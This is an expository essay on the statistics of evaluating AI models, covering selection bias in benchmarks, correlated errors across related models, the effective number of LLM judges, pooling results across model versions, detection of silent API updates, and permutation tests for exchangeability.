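Benchmark creators sometimes keep only the questions that current models get wrong, so the test stays difficult. The selection then depends on which models they used. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate questions and two equally good models, A and B, which each solve 600.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 450 | 150 |
| A fails | 150 | 250 |

If the creators keep the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0% on the benchmark and B scores 37.5%. A later model that is no better than A could also score 37.5%, which would look like rapid progress. A close relative of A that shares many of its weaknesses would score lower, even if it were equally able.

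The remaining questions are as exchangeable with one another as they were before the selection, because the same rule applied to all of them. The selection does break the symmetry between the models, since only A's failures determined which questions were kept. It also makes the 400 questions unrepresentative of the 1,000, so a score on them is not a valid estimate of the score on similar questions in general.

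Part of A's disadvantage may disappear on a second run. If A solves some of the questions half the time, the creators kept many of them only because A happened to fail once. Selection also increases the share of questions with a wrong answer key. If 20 of the 1,000 candidates have a wrong key and A is marked wrong on all of them, their share rises from 2% of the candidates to 5% of the selected questions.

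Security tests can have the opposite bias. Llewellyn and colleagues note that people often build attack prompts iteratively around known vulnerabilities. If they keep the prompts that worked against one model, that model will look more vulnerable than an equally weak model with different weaknesses. A developer who then fixes those vulnerabilities will lower the attack success rate on the test by more than the success rate of attacks in general.

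Creators can correct for the selection if they also keep a random sample of the questions that A solved. In the example, they could include 60 of those 600 and give each a weight of ten. The weighted score would then be 60% for A and about 60% for B. A later model's weighted score would be comparable to these, provided the model had not trained on the questions.

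## Do models that share training data count as separate evidence?

An evaluator learns less from each additional item if the items are correlated, and the same is true of models. If an evaluator tests ten variants and none fails, the result is reassuring about an eleventh only to the extent that the ten could have failed separately.

Correlation between models is sometimes helpful. A base model's failure on a tax question is good evidence about its fine-tune because the two are similar. Correlation becomes a problem when an evaluator counts related models as separate evidence about something else, such as models from other developers or the right answer to a question that several models have judged.

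### Why models fail together

A fine-tune starts from the weights of its base model and tends to keep the base model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model that handles images with a related text-only model. On multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, the two models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Distillation can also pass on mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied small physics classifiers distilled from larger ones. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. However, distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

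The mistakes a student model inherits from its teacher depend on the training method. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, an error that the students almost never made at first. The students then wrote their own answers and learned from the teacher's assessment of each token. One training objective pushed the students towards the teacher's choices and raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 steps. Another adjusted each choice in proportion to how often the student already made it, and raised the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Some students with this second objective picked up the error when training lasted five times as long.

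Models from different developers can share mistakes too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro suggests three possible causes, which the study does not separate: overlapping training text from the public internet, similar post-training on human feedback, and similar architectures.

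The figure of 0.77 also overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated forecasts that scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the outcomes are coin tosses, the forecasters' errors will still have a correlation of 0.96.

### The same wrong answers

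Kim and colleagues avoided this problem on multiple-choice tests by counting how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm. The table gives the average agreement and the effects they estimated by regression. The columns after the third are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance | Effect of same developer | Effect of both being more accurate |
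|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 | +7 | +5 |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 | +2 | +14 |

The last column compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation above average. On Helm, that difference in accuracy matters much more than sharing a developer. On HuggingFace, where the base architectures are public, sharing an architecture added another 8 points.

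The effect of accuracy has at least two possible explanations. Better models may be converging on the same beliefs. They also make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key, where even unrelated models would give the same answer.

The third dataset has 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. Kim and colleagues measured each model's error against human ratings and again found that errors were highly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different developers. As with Spiro's forecasts, part of this correlation arises because both models' errors are calculated from the same human rating. Sharing a developer added only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01.

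Developers do not always disclose how their models are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. An evaluator who relied on developers' names would have counted the two models as separate evidence.

### Shared difficulty and shared ancestry

Models can fail on the same items without any special relationship between them, because some items are hard for every model. Engineers studied shared failures in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote.

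Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on input $x$. Given the input, two randomly drawn programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta),\qquad p=E[\theta].$$

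This is de Finetti's covariance identity, with programs in place of runs. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

An exchangeable model of AI systems allows this kind of correlation because it is the same for every pair, but shared ancestry can make some pairs more correlated than others. If coin 2 always copies coin 1, those two land tails together 50% of the time, while coins 1 and 3 still do so 26% of the time. Swapping the labels of coins 2 and 3 now changes the probabilities, so the three coins are not exchangeable. Likewise, a base model and its fine-tune are not exchangeable with an unrelated model if the first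 two share failures that item difficulty does not explain.

Even a small correlation matters when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures and the rest cause between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The correlation between two programs' failures is only about 0.03, yet they fail together about 145 times as often as they would if they were independent. A majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, while an engineer who assumed independence would expect five to be enough.

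In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on real programs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on every version.

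Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed 99% of its tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of those tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited.

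Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed all of the same tests. If their failures were independent, we would expect the pair to share about 0.3 failures. Nobody could have picked out these two programs in advance, so an engineer could reasonably have judged the 27 versions exchangeable before testing. An AI evaluator often does know in advance which models are related, so the labels are informative. The experiment also shows that separate development alone does not make failures independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply.

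Question difficulty and shared ancestry can both make models' answers correlate, and their effects are hard to separate. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with an item response model that gave every answer option its own difficulty, to allow for tempting wrong answers. Much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

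However, the analysis estimates difficulty from the models whose correlation is in question. If it includes only OpenAI models and they all fail an item, the item will look hard, even if other developers' models would find it easy. When Jo and colleagues fitted the statistical model to OpenAI models alone, the remaining correlations looked like noise. As they added other developers' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared.

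They also prove that for any joint distribution of passes and failures, some hidden quantity makes the results independent once it is known. That quantity could simply be the whole pattern of results. A flexible enough model can therefore fit any correlation, so an evaluator needs more than good statistical fit to decide which shared causes to treat as properties of the items.

The HuggingFace data gave clearer evidence of ancestry. With two abilities per model, the models formed two clusters, which matched their families and contributors better than they matched any specialisation by subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also traced part of a marginal excess of correlation among 24 models to two pairs of near-duplicates.

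### Nine judges and two effective votes

Evaluators often ask several models to judge the same answer and take a majority vote. An evaluator can work out the effective number of judges in the same way as for questions on a shared passage. Suppose $k$ judges' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. Setting the variance of their average equal to that of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges gives

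$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives

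$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}=2.18.$$

At the same average correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95 independent ones and a hundred would be worth 2.52. The limit is $1/\rho$, or 2.56.

Kohli notes that the formula assumes roughly equal correlations. If the judges' error variances are equal, the variance of this panel's average vote depends on the correlations only through their mean. Differences between the correlations matter more when choosing a panel. Correlations between pairs of the nine judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the least correlated pair is worth 1.72 independent judges and the most correlated pair is worth 1.25.

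The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only about 91% of the time.

Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that this measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall. That is good evidence that difficulty for humans is not the main cause, but some items may be easy for people and hard for language models. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the votes were for "contradiction", which suggests a shared bias. Judges who share a bias can still be exchangeable, because exchangeability allows dependence.

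### When two models are both wrong

A second model can catch the first model's mistakes only if it doesn't make them too. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the definition of correlation gives

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is what the joint error rate would be if errors were independent. When the error rates are equal, the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's, and $\rho\,p(1-p)$ is the variance of $\theta$. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses that identity to study when repeated attempts by AI agents are worth combining.

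In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They used both the models' text answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

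The formula shows why the benefit is small. These examples assume that both models have the same error rate.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.01% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.01% | 0.27% |

At an error rate of 20%, the lower correlation reduces the joint error rate by 1.6 points, while cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it by 3 points. Gorbett and colleagues found a slightly smaller benefit from changing family, even after leaving out families with only one model: the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the independence term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Using probes instead of text answers lowered the joint error rate from 13.3% to 9.1%, and accuracy also explains nearly all of that drop.

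Individual pairs of models had joint error rates between 0.5% and 29%, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how well it will check another model. But when failures are rare, as in the last two rows of the table, nearly all of the joint error comes from correlation, and the same drop in correlation removes over a quarter of it.

### When every model is wrong

Pairwise correlations do not determine how often a larger group of models fails together. Suppose three exchangeable models each fail half of the items, and any two of them fail independently. If all three are independent, they all fail together on one item in eight. If either one or all three fail on each item, with the four possible patterns equally likely, they all fail together on one item in four. If either none or two fail on each item, they never all fail together.

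For $m$ models drawn from a large exchangeable population, the chance that all of them fail is $E[\theta^m]$. The average error rate and the pairwise correlation determine only $E[\theta]$ and $E[\theta^2]$, so $E[\theta^m]$ can still vary widely. If there are items that every model fails, adding models cannot reduce the joint failure rate below the share of such items.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) examined the results of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval: 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted that all the models would fail 2.1% of the problems, and one fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. No method that selects one of the 67 answers could score above 94.8% on these problems.

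Some of the 17 may reflect bad grading. A wrong answer key would make every model fail, and a grader that rejects an unusual format could do the same. A grading problem is more plausible because the best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% here, even though Chen elsewhere groups MATH-500 with benchmarks that current models have nearly mastered.

The format of the questions also made a large difference. On multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, none of the 130 questions was missed by all 52 models, which puts a 95% upper limit of 3% on the share of such questions. When the models had to answer without options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. The models may have shared just as many gaps in their knowledge on the multiple-choice version, because guessing could hide them. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about 3 in 10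 million. Five language models graded the free-response answers, and they may have shared some mistakes of their own.

### Ten clean variants

The choice of unit matters most when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator gives ten variants 300 safety tests each, 3,000 different tests in all, and no variant fails any of them. How rare are failures?

If every test of every variant has the same failure rate $p$ and the results are independent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 tests is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so full pooling gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate.

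To learn about an eleventh variant, an evaluator may need to know what share of variants are *bad*, meaning that they fail often enough that 300 tests would almost certainly reveal it. If the ten variants are independent draws from a population in which a share $q$ are bad, the chance that none is bad is $(1-q)^{10}$, which falls to 5% only when $q$ reaches 26%.

| What the evaluator assumes | Independent units | Quantity | 95% upper bound |
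|---|---|---|---|
| All variants have the same failure rate | 3,000 tests | Failure rate | 0.1% |
| Only one variant's results are relevant | 300 tests | That variant's failure rate | 1.0% |
| Variants are independent draws | 10 variants | Share of bad variants | 26% |
| Relatives count as two draws | 2 variants | Share of bad variants | 78% |

A bound on the share of bad variants can conflict with a bound on the failure rate. Suppose 20% of variants are bad and fail 5% of tests, while the rest never fail. Ten random variants would include no bad ones about 11% of the time, so the result would not be surprising. Yet the average failure rate across variants would be 1%, ten times the bound from full pooling.

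The bound of 0.1% also depends on using different tests for each variant. If all ten variants took the same 300 tests and behaved almost identically, the evaluator would have little more than 300 tests' worth of evidence, and a bound of about 1.0% would be more appropriate.

The last row of the table is a heuristic that applies the effective-number formula to whole variants. At a correlation of 0.44, ten variants count as two. That correlation is close to Kohli's 0.39, but Kohli measured how errors coincide across items. The evaluator here needs the correlation of *being bad* across related variants, which can't be estimated from ten clean variants.

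Even if the evaluator knew that the correlation was 0.44, the bound would depend on how the correlation arose. Suppose there is a 44% chance that all ten variants inherit the same condition, bad or clean, from a common ancestor, and that otherwise they are independent. The upper bound on the share of bad variants is then 89%. If each family of variants instead has its own share of bad members, drawn from a Beta distribution that gives the same correlation, the bound is 70%.

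As with the spread among variants, only testing more variants would help much. The evaluator would need 59 clean variants, drawn independently from the population of interest, to bring the upper bound on the share of bad variants below 5%.

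## Can results from earlier versions inform the evaluation of a new one?

An evaluator who needs results from more variants will often find them among earlier versions of the same model. But judging those versions exchangeable with the new one means that swapping the labels "old" and "new" makes no difference, so the new version is as likely to be worse than the old one as better. With five versions, every order of quality is equally likely, so the chance that each version beats the one before is 1 in 120. Few evaluators would accept this, and anyone who confidently expects a new release to be an improvement is not treating the versions as exchangeable.

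### Why the order matters

Later releases tend to be stronger because developers gain computing power, data and better methods. Neighbouring versions also tend to be more alike than distant ones, since developers often reuse earlier weights or training data. If each update changes a model's success rate by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, versions one update apart typically differ by 5 points and versions nine updates apart by 15. If the versions were exchangeable, every pair would typically differ by the same amount.

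*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) also points out that benchmark results affect what developers choose to improve. If version 1 fails a set of tax questions, its developer may add tax material to the training data for version 2, which would make the old failure a poor guide to the new version. The same failure on a private test would be a better guide, because the developer would not have known to fix it.

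### Seeds and checkpoints

Some differences between versions don't reflect a trend. A developer can train the same model several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. The seeds are arbitrary, so an evaluator has good reason to judge the resulting models exchangeable.

Checkpoints from a single training run are different, because a checkpoint's number shows how much training the model has had. Late in training, when progress is slow, an evaluator might still treat the fluctuations of nearby checkpoints around the trend as exchangeable. For example, a model might improve by 0.1 points per checkpoint, while each checkpoint's score also fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The latest score then estimates the current point on the trend with a typical error of 1 point. Averaging the last six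 scores reduces this error to about 0.5 points, but averaging the last 20 raises it to almost 1 point, because the average lags further behind the trend. In practice, adjacent checkpoints share most of their training, so their fluctuations are probably correlated and averaging would help less.

The average describes the training process at that stage, but it may not describe the checkpoint the developer releases, which could be better or worse than its neighbours. Developers also use scores to choose that checkpoint. If they pick the highest scorer from ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error of 1 point, its score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint is no longer exchangeable with the other nine, so the evaluator should test it again.

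Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of one model can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the test setup can change its score by more than 5 points. A two-point gain between releases may therefore not reflect a better model.

### An older version as a prior

In October 2025, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, proposed using an older version's results as a prior for a newer one. Their method, Bayes@N, starts with a flat prior for each question and adds the old version's successes and failures to it. It then updates this prior with the new version's results. For passes and failures, with $D$ old runs and $N$ new runs per question, the estimated success rate is

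$$\hat p=\frac{1+D\,\bar x_{\text{old}}+N\,\bar x_{\text{new}}}{2+D+N},$$

where $\bar x_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar x_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' average scores. An old run counts exactly as much as a new one. If the old version scored 0.50 over 16 runs per question and the new version scores 0.60 over four, the estimate is 0.52.

Hariri and colleagues tested the use of old results on eight simulated models and 30 questions. Each model's success rates on the questions came from a Beta distribution. To simulate an update, they randomly raised or lowered each of the distribution's two parameters by 1, then drew new success rates. The ranking of the eight models changed in about 86% of 50,000 simulated sets of updates, though usually not by much. Including a few old runs per question made the estimated ranking more accurate when there were few new runs. But once there were many new runs,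 including 16 old runs per question made the ranking less accurate than ignoring the old version.

The simulated updates have almost no trend, so models get worse about as often as they get better. Each update also redraws the success rate on every question, so the new version is no more likely to solve a question that the old version always solved than any other. Real versions probably resemble each other more closely, which would make old results more useful than in the simulation, though a steady upward trend would make them less useful.

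Ranking models is also an easier test of the method than estimating their scores. If all eight models improved by 10 points, combining 16 old runs with four new ones would make each estimate about 7 points lower than if the old runs had shown the same improvement, but the ranking might still be right. A ninth model with no earlier version would not have its estimate lowered in this way, so it could rank too high. Hariri and colleagues leave the question of how many old runs to use to future work.

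### Allowing for drift

*Drift* is change over time in a model, in its items or in the conditions of testing. The simplest way to allow for it is to assume that the new version's latent quality equals the old version's plus a random change:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\delta,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(m,\tau^2).$$

Here $m$ is the expected improvement and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the drift. If the old estimate $y_{\text{old}}$ has standard deviation $s_{\text{old}}$ and the new result $y_{\text{new}}$ has standard deviation $s_{\text{new}}$, the combined estimate is

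$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=w\,y_{\text{new}}+(1-w)(y_{\text{old}}+m),\qquad w=\frac{s_{\text{old}}^2+\tau^2}{s_{\text{old}}^2+\tau^2+s_{\text{new}}^2}.$$

This is partial pooling with the old result as the centre. The old result gets less weight when there is drift, because drift makes it a less precise guide to the new version.

Suppose the old estimate is 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a smaller test of the new version gives 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The table assumes no expected improvement ($m=0$).

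| Drift standard deviation | Weight of the new result | Combined estimate | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 33% | 0.73 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.76 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.037 |

Without drift, the old result gets more weight than the new one because it is twice as precise. With a drift of 0.05, the new result gets most of the weight. The last row also applies to a result from four updates ago if each update adds an independent drift of 0.05, because the variances add. An evaluator who uses a drift of 0.05 and also expects an improvement of 0.05 would estimate 0.78.

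The two results are weak evidence about which row is right. A gap of 0.10 or more would occur about 3% of the time with no drift and about 14% of the time with a drift of 0.05. To estimate the drift, an evaluator needs results from earlier updates and must judge that the updates are exchangeable, even though the versions are not. If the sequence of updates could also continue indefinitely, de Finetti's theorem applies to the changes in quality. But updates are scarce, and even if the evaluator knew the exact effects of ten earlier ones, the estimated standard deviation would still be off by about a quarter. A minor patch and a complete retraining are also unlikely to be exchangeable.

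The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two results are independent. If both versions were tested on the same unusually easy items, both scores would overestimate the population score, and combining them would not remove the error.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

*Benchmark prediction* estimates a new model's score from a few of its own results and the full results of other models. The theory behind it often treats models as interchangeable. For example, the guarantees in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) assume that the new model and the earlier ones are independent draws from one distribution. A new release that is stronger than all its predecessors fits that assumption poorly.

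Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this matters by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. In one test, the methods learned from a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they learned from the weakest half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

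| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model with weighted items | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Bias-corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On stronger models, the regression that did best on similar models had nearly three times the error of a plain average. Only the bias-corrected estimator, which adjusts its predictions using the new model's own results, beat the plain average on these stronger models. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by a small margin.

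Part of the problem is shrinkage. If earlier models averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best estimate would give a new model's 50-item score about two thirds of the weight and the earlier average the rest. A new model with a true score of 80% would then receive an estimate of about 70%. With 200 items, though, shrinkage would cause an error of only about 3 points in this example, while the regressions still had errors of 11.1 points, so it can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is items that every weak model fails. Those items don't tell weak models apart, so a regression gives them no weight, and a stronger model gets no credit for solving them.

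Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern on seven benchmarks, using 30 earlier models and a tenth of the items. Their own regression method had a typical error of 1.9 points on similar models. The error rose to 11.4 points when the method was trained on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%, and was 8.6 points when it was trained on the weakest 70%. The mean of a random sample of items had an error of 3.8 points on the strongest models in both cases. Only the bias-corrected estimator did better, with errors of 3.6 and 3.5 points, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

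Bowyer and colleagues also held out whole families of models, such as all the Qwen models, and the error of their regression method stayed at 1.9 points. In these data, a new family was much easier to predict than a new level of ability.

Both studies sorted the models by score instead of by release date. This makes prediction harder than it would usually be in practice, since successive releases often overlap in ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used real release dates to test *BenchPress*, which predicts a model's overall scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. They tested it on 27 models, the latest being GPT-5.1. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress was given one of the new model's scores, 4.8 points with five and 2.6 points with ten.

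These medians make the predictions look better than they are, because they count each known score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 30 scores and BenchPress is given ten of them, three quarters of the real predictions have larger errors than the reported median. If errors are normally distributed, this way of counting alone would lower the median from 4.8 to about 2.9 as the number of known scores rose from five to ten. Most of the last improvement may therefore come from the counting, but most of the earlier drop from 9.2 to 4.8 is real.

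In a separate test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models from either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave better predictions, as we would expect if neighbouring releases are more alike.

### Models that change without notice

A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the provider can change it without changing its name, so an evaluator may unknowingly combine results from two versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration of such changes using 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) summarises their work as showing that the models' accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour shifted measurably over several months.

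*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. An endpoint is an address where users send prompts to a particular model. For each check, the researchers sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

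Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 algebra questions. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it detects any lasting change in the output probabilities, including one caused by new hardware or software, and a detected change may not affect the model's success rate. It also needs an endpoint that returns these probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output, and applies it to 131 endpoints.

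Unannounced changes need a different model of drift from the one above, because most of the time nothing changes. If changes happen once a year on average, there is about an 8% chance of one between two tests a month apart. If the results are again 0.70 and then 0.80, and any change has a standard deviation of 0.05, the results raise the probability of a change from 8% to 19%, and the combined estimate is 0.73. For an announced update with the same drift, the estimate was 0.76.

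Outsiders often can't tell from a provider's documentation whether a model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

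Requesting a dated version therefore reduces but does not remove the risk. The provider may also change the instructions, filters or other software around the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies check each update against fixed safety and performance standards before adopting it. An evaluator could similarly rerun some of the old items before pooling new runs with earlier ones.

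### When the new version is probably better

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that evaluating a new version with the old version's prior can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be at least as good.

For example, suppose an old system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 10% or zero. If the evaluator uses the same prior for the new system and it passes 50 tests, a failure rate of 10% becomes very unlikely, and the expected failure rate falls to 0.05%. Now suppose the developers would have improved a bad system, so that the new failure rate is 2% if the old one was 10%, and zero if the old one was zero. The new system is then never worse than the old one, but any remaining faults are harder to find. A system with a 2% failure rate passes 50 tests more than a third of the time, so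 the expected failure rate after the same tests is 0.53%, about ten times the evaluator's estimate.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate the worst case for a given level of confidence that the new system is at least as good as the old one. The table shows the expected number of failures per million uses after the new system has passed every test. It uses one of their examples, in which the old system's failure rate has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000.

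| Tests passed | Old distribution as the prior | Worst case if certainly no worse | Worst case if 90% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

The estimate from the old prior is only slightly optimistic after 1,000 tests, but after 100,000 it is about a third of the worst-case figure, even if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one. If the evaluator is 90% confident that it is no worse, no number of successful tests can bring the worst case below 86 failures per million. These worst-case figures are upper limits, and a real update may be much safer. But an evaluator who relies on the old prior assumes that the update did not have the pattern behind the worst case, which a clean test record cannot rule out.

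Littlewood and colleagues discuss hierarchical models that pool the failure rates of old and new systems, but they warn that software systems are often not similar enough to justify this. Their own analysis concerns a replacement that does the same job in the same conditions, such as a new safety system for an existing nuclear plant. But people often give a new AI model harder tasks than they gave its predecessor, so it can fail more often in use even if it is better at every old task.

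## Can exchangeability be tested?

An evaluator can test for particular failures of exchangeability, such as a steady trend across versions, but no finite set of results can confirm that exchangeability holds.

### What one set of results can show

Exchangeability is a property of a distribution, and a sequence of results is a single draw from it. No sequence is impossible under exchangeability. Twelve failures followed by twelve passes have the same probability as any other ordering of those results. A test therefore needs an alternative that makes the observed order much more probable, such as a change in the model halfway through.

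Some failures of exchangeability are almost impossible to detect. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sequence of coin tosses in which the first coin has a different bias from all the others. The sequence is not exchangeable, but one toss of the first coin isn't enough to show that. The paper also explains why nobody can distinguish an exchangeable sequence from an iid one by looking at it. The weak-or-strong variant, for example, produces a sequence with a success rate of either 0.2 or 0.8, and in both cases the sequence looks just like tosses of a biased coin.

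Extendibility is just as hard to establish. In the earlier example of a model that solved 250 of 500 items, an evaluator who had been certain of that total can't extend the results to a 501st item, but one who had a flat prior on the success rate can. Given the total, both consider every arrangement of the 250 successes equally likely, so the order of the results can't help decide between their beliefs. The only evidence that could is the total, which is a single observation. Repeating the benchmark many times would show how much the total varies, but it still wouldn't establish anything with certainty about items beyond the 500.

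### A permutation test for a trend

A *permutation test* compares the observed order with all the orders that exchangeability makes equally likely. Suppose five versions of a model, in order of release, score 61, 64, 63, 68 and 70. A test for an upward trend counts the pairs in which the later version has the higher score. Nine of the ten pairs meet this condition, all except 64 and 63.

Five scores have 120 possible orders. In one of them, all ten pairs are in increasing order, and in four of them, exactly nine pairs are. Under exchangeability all 120 orders are equally likely, so the chance of nine or more increasing pairs is 5/120, or 0.042. This is the test's *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. If exchangeability holds, an evaluator who rejects it whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

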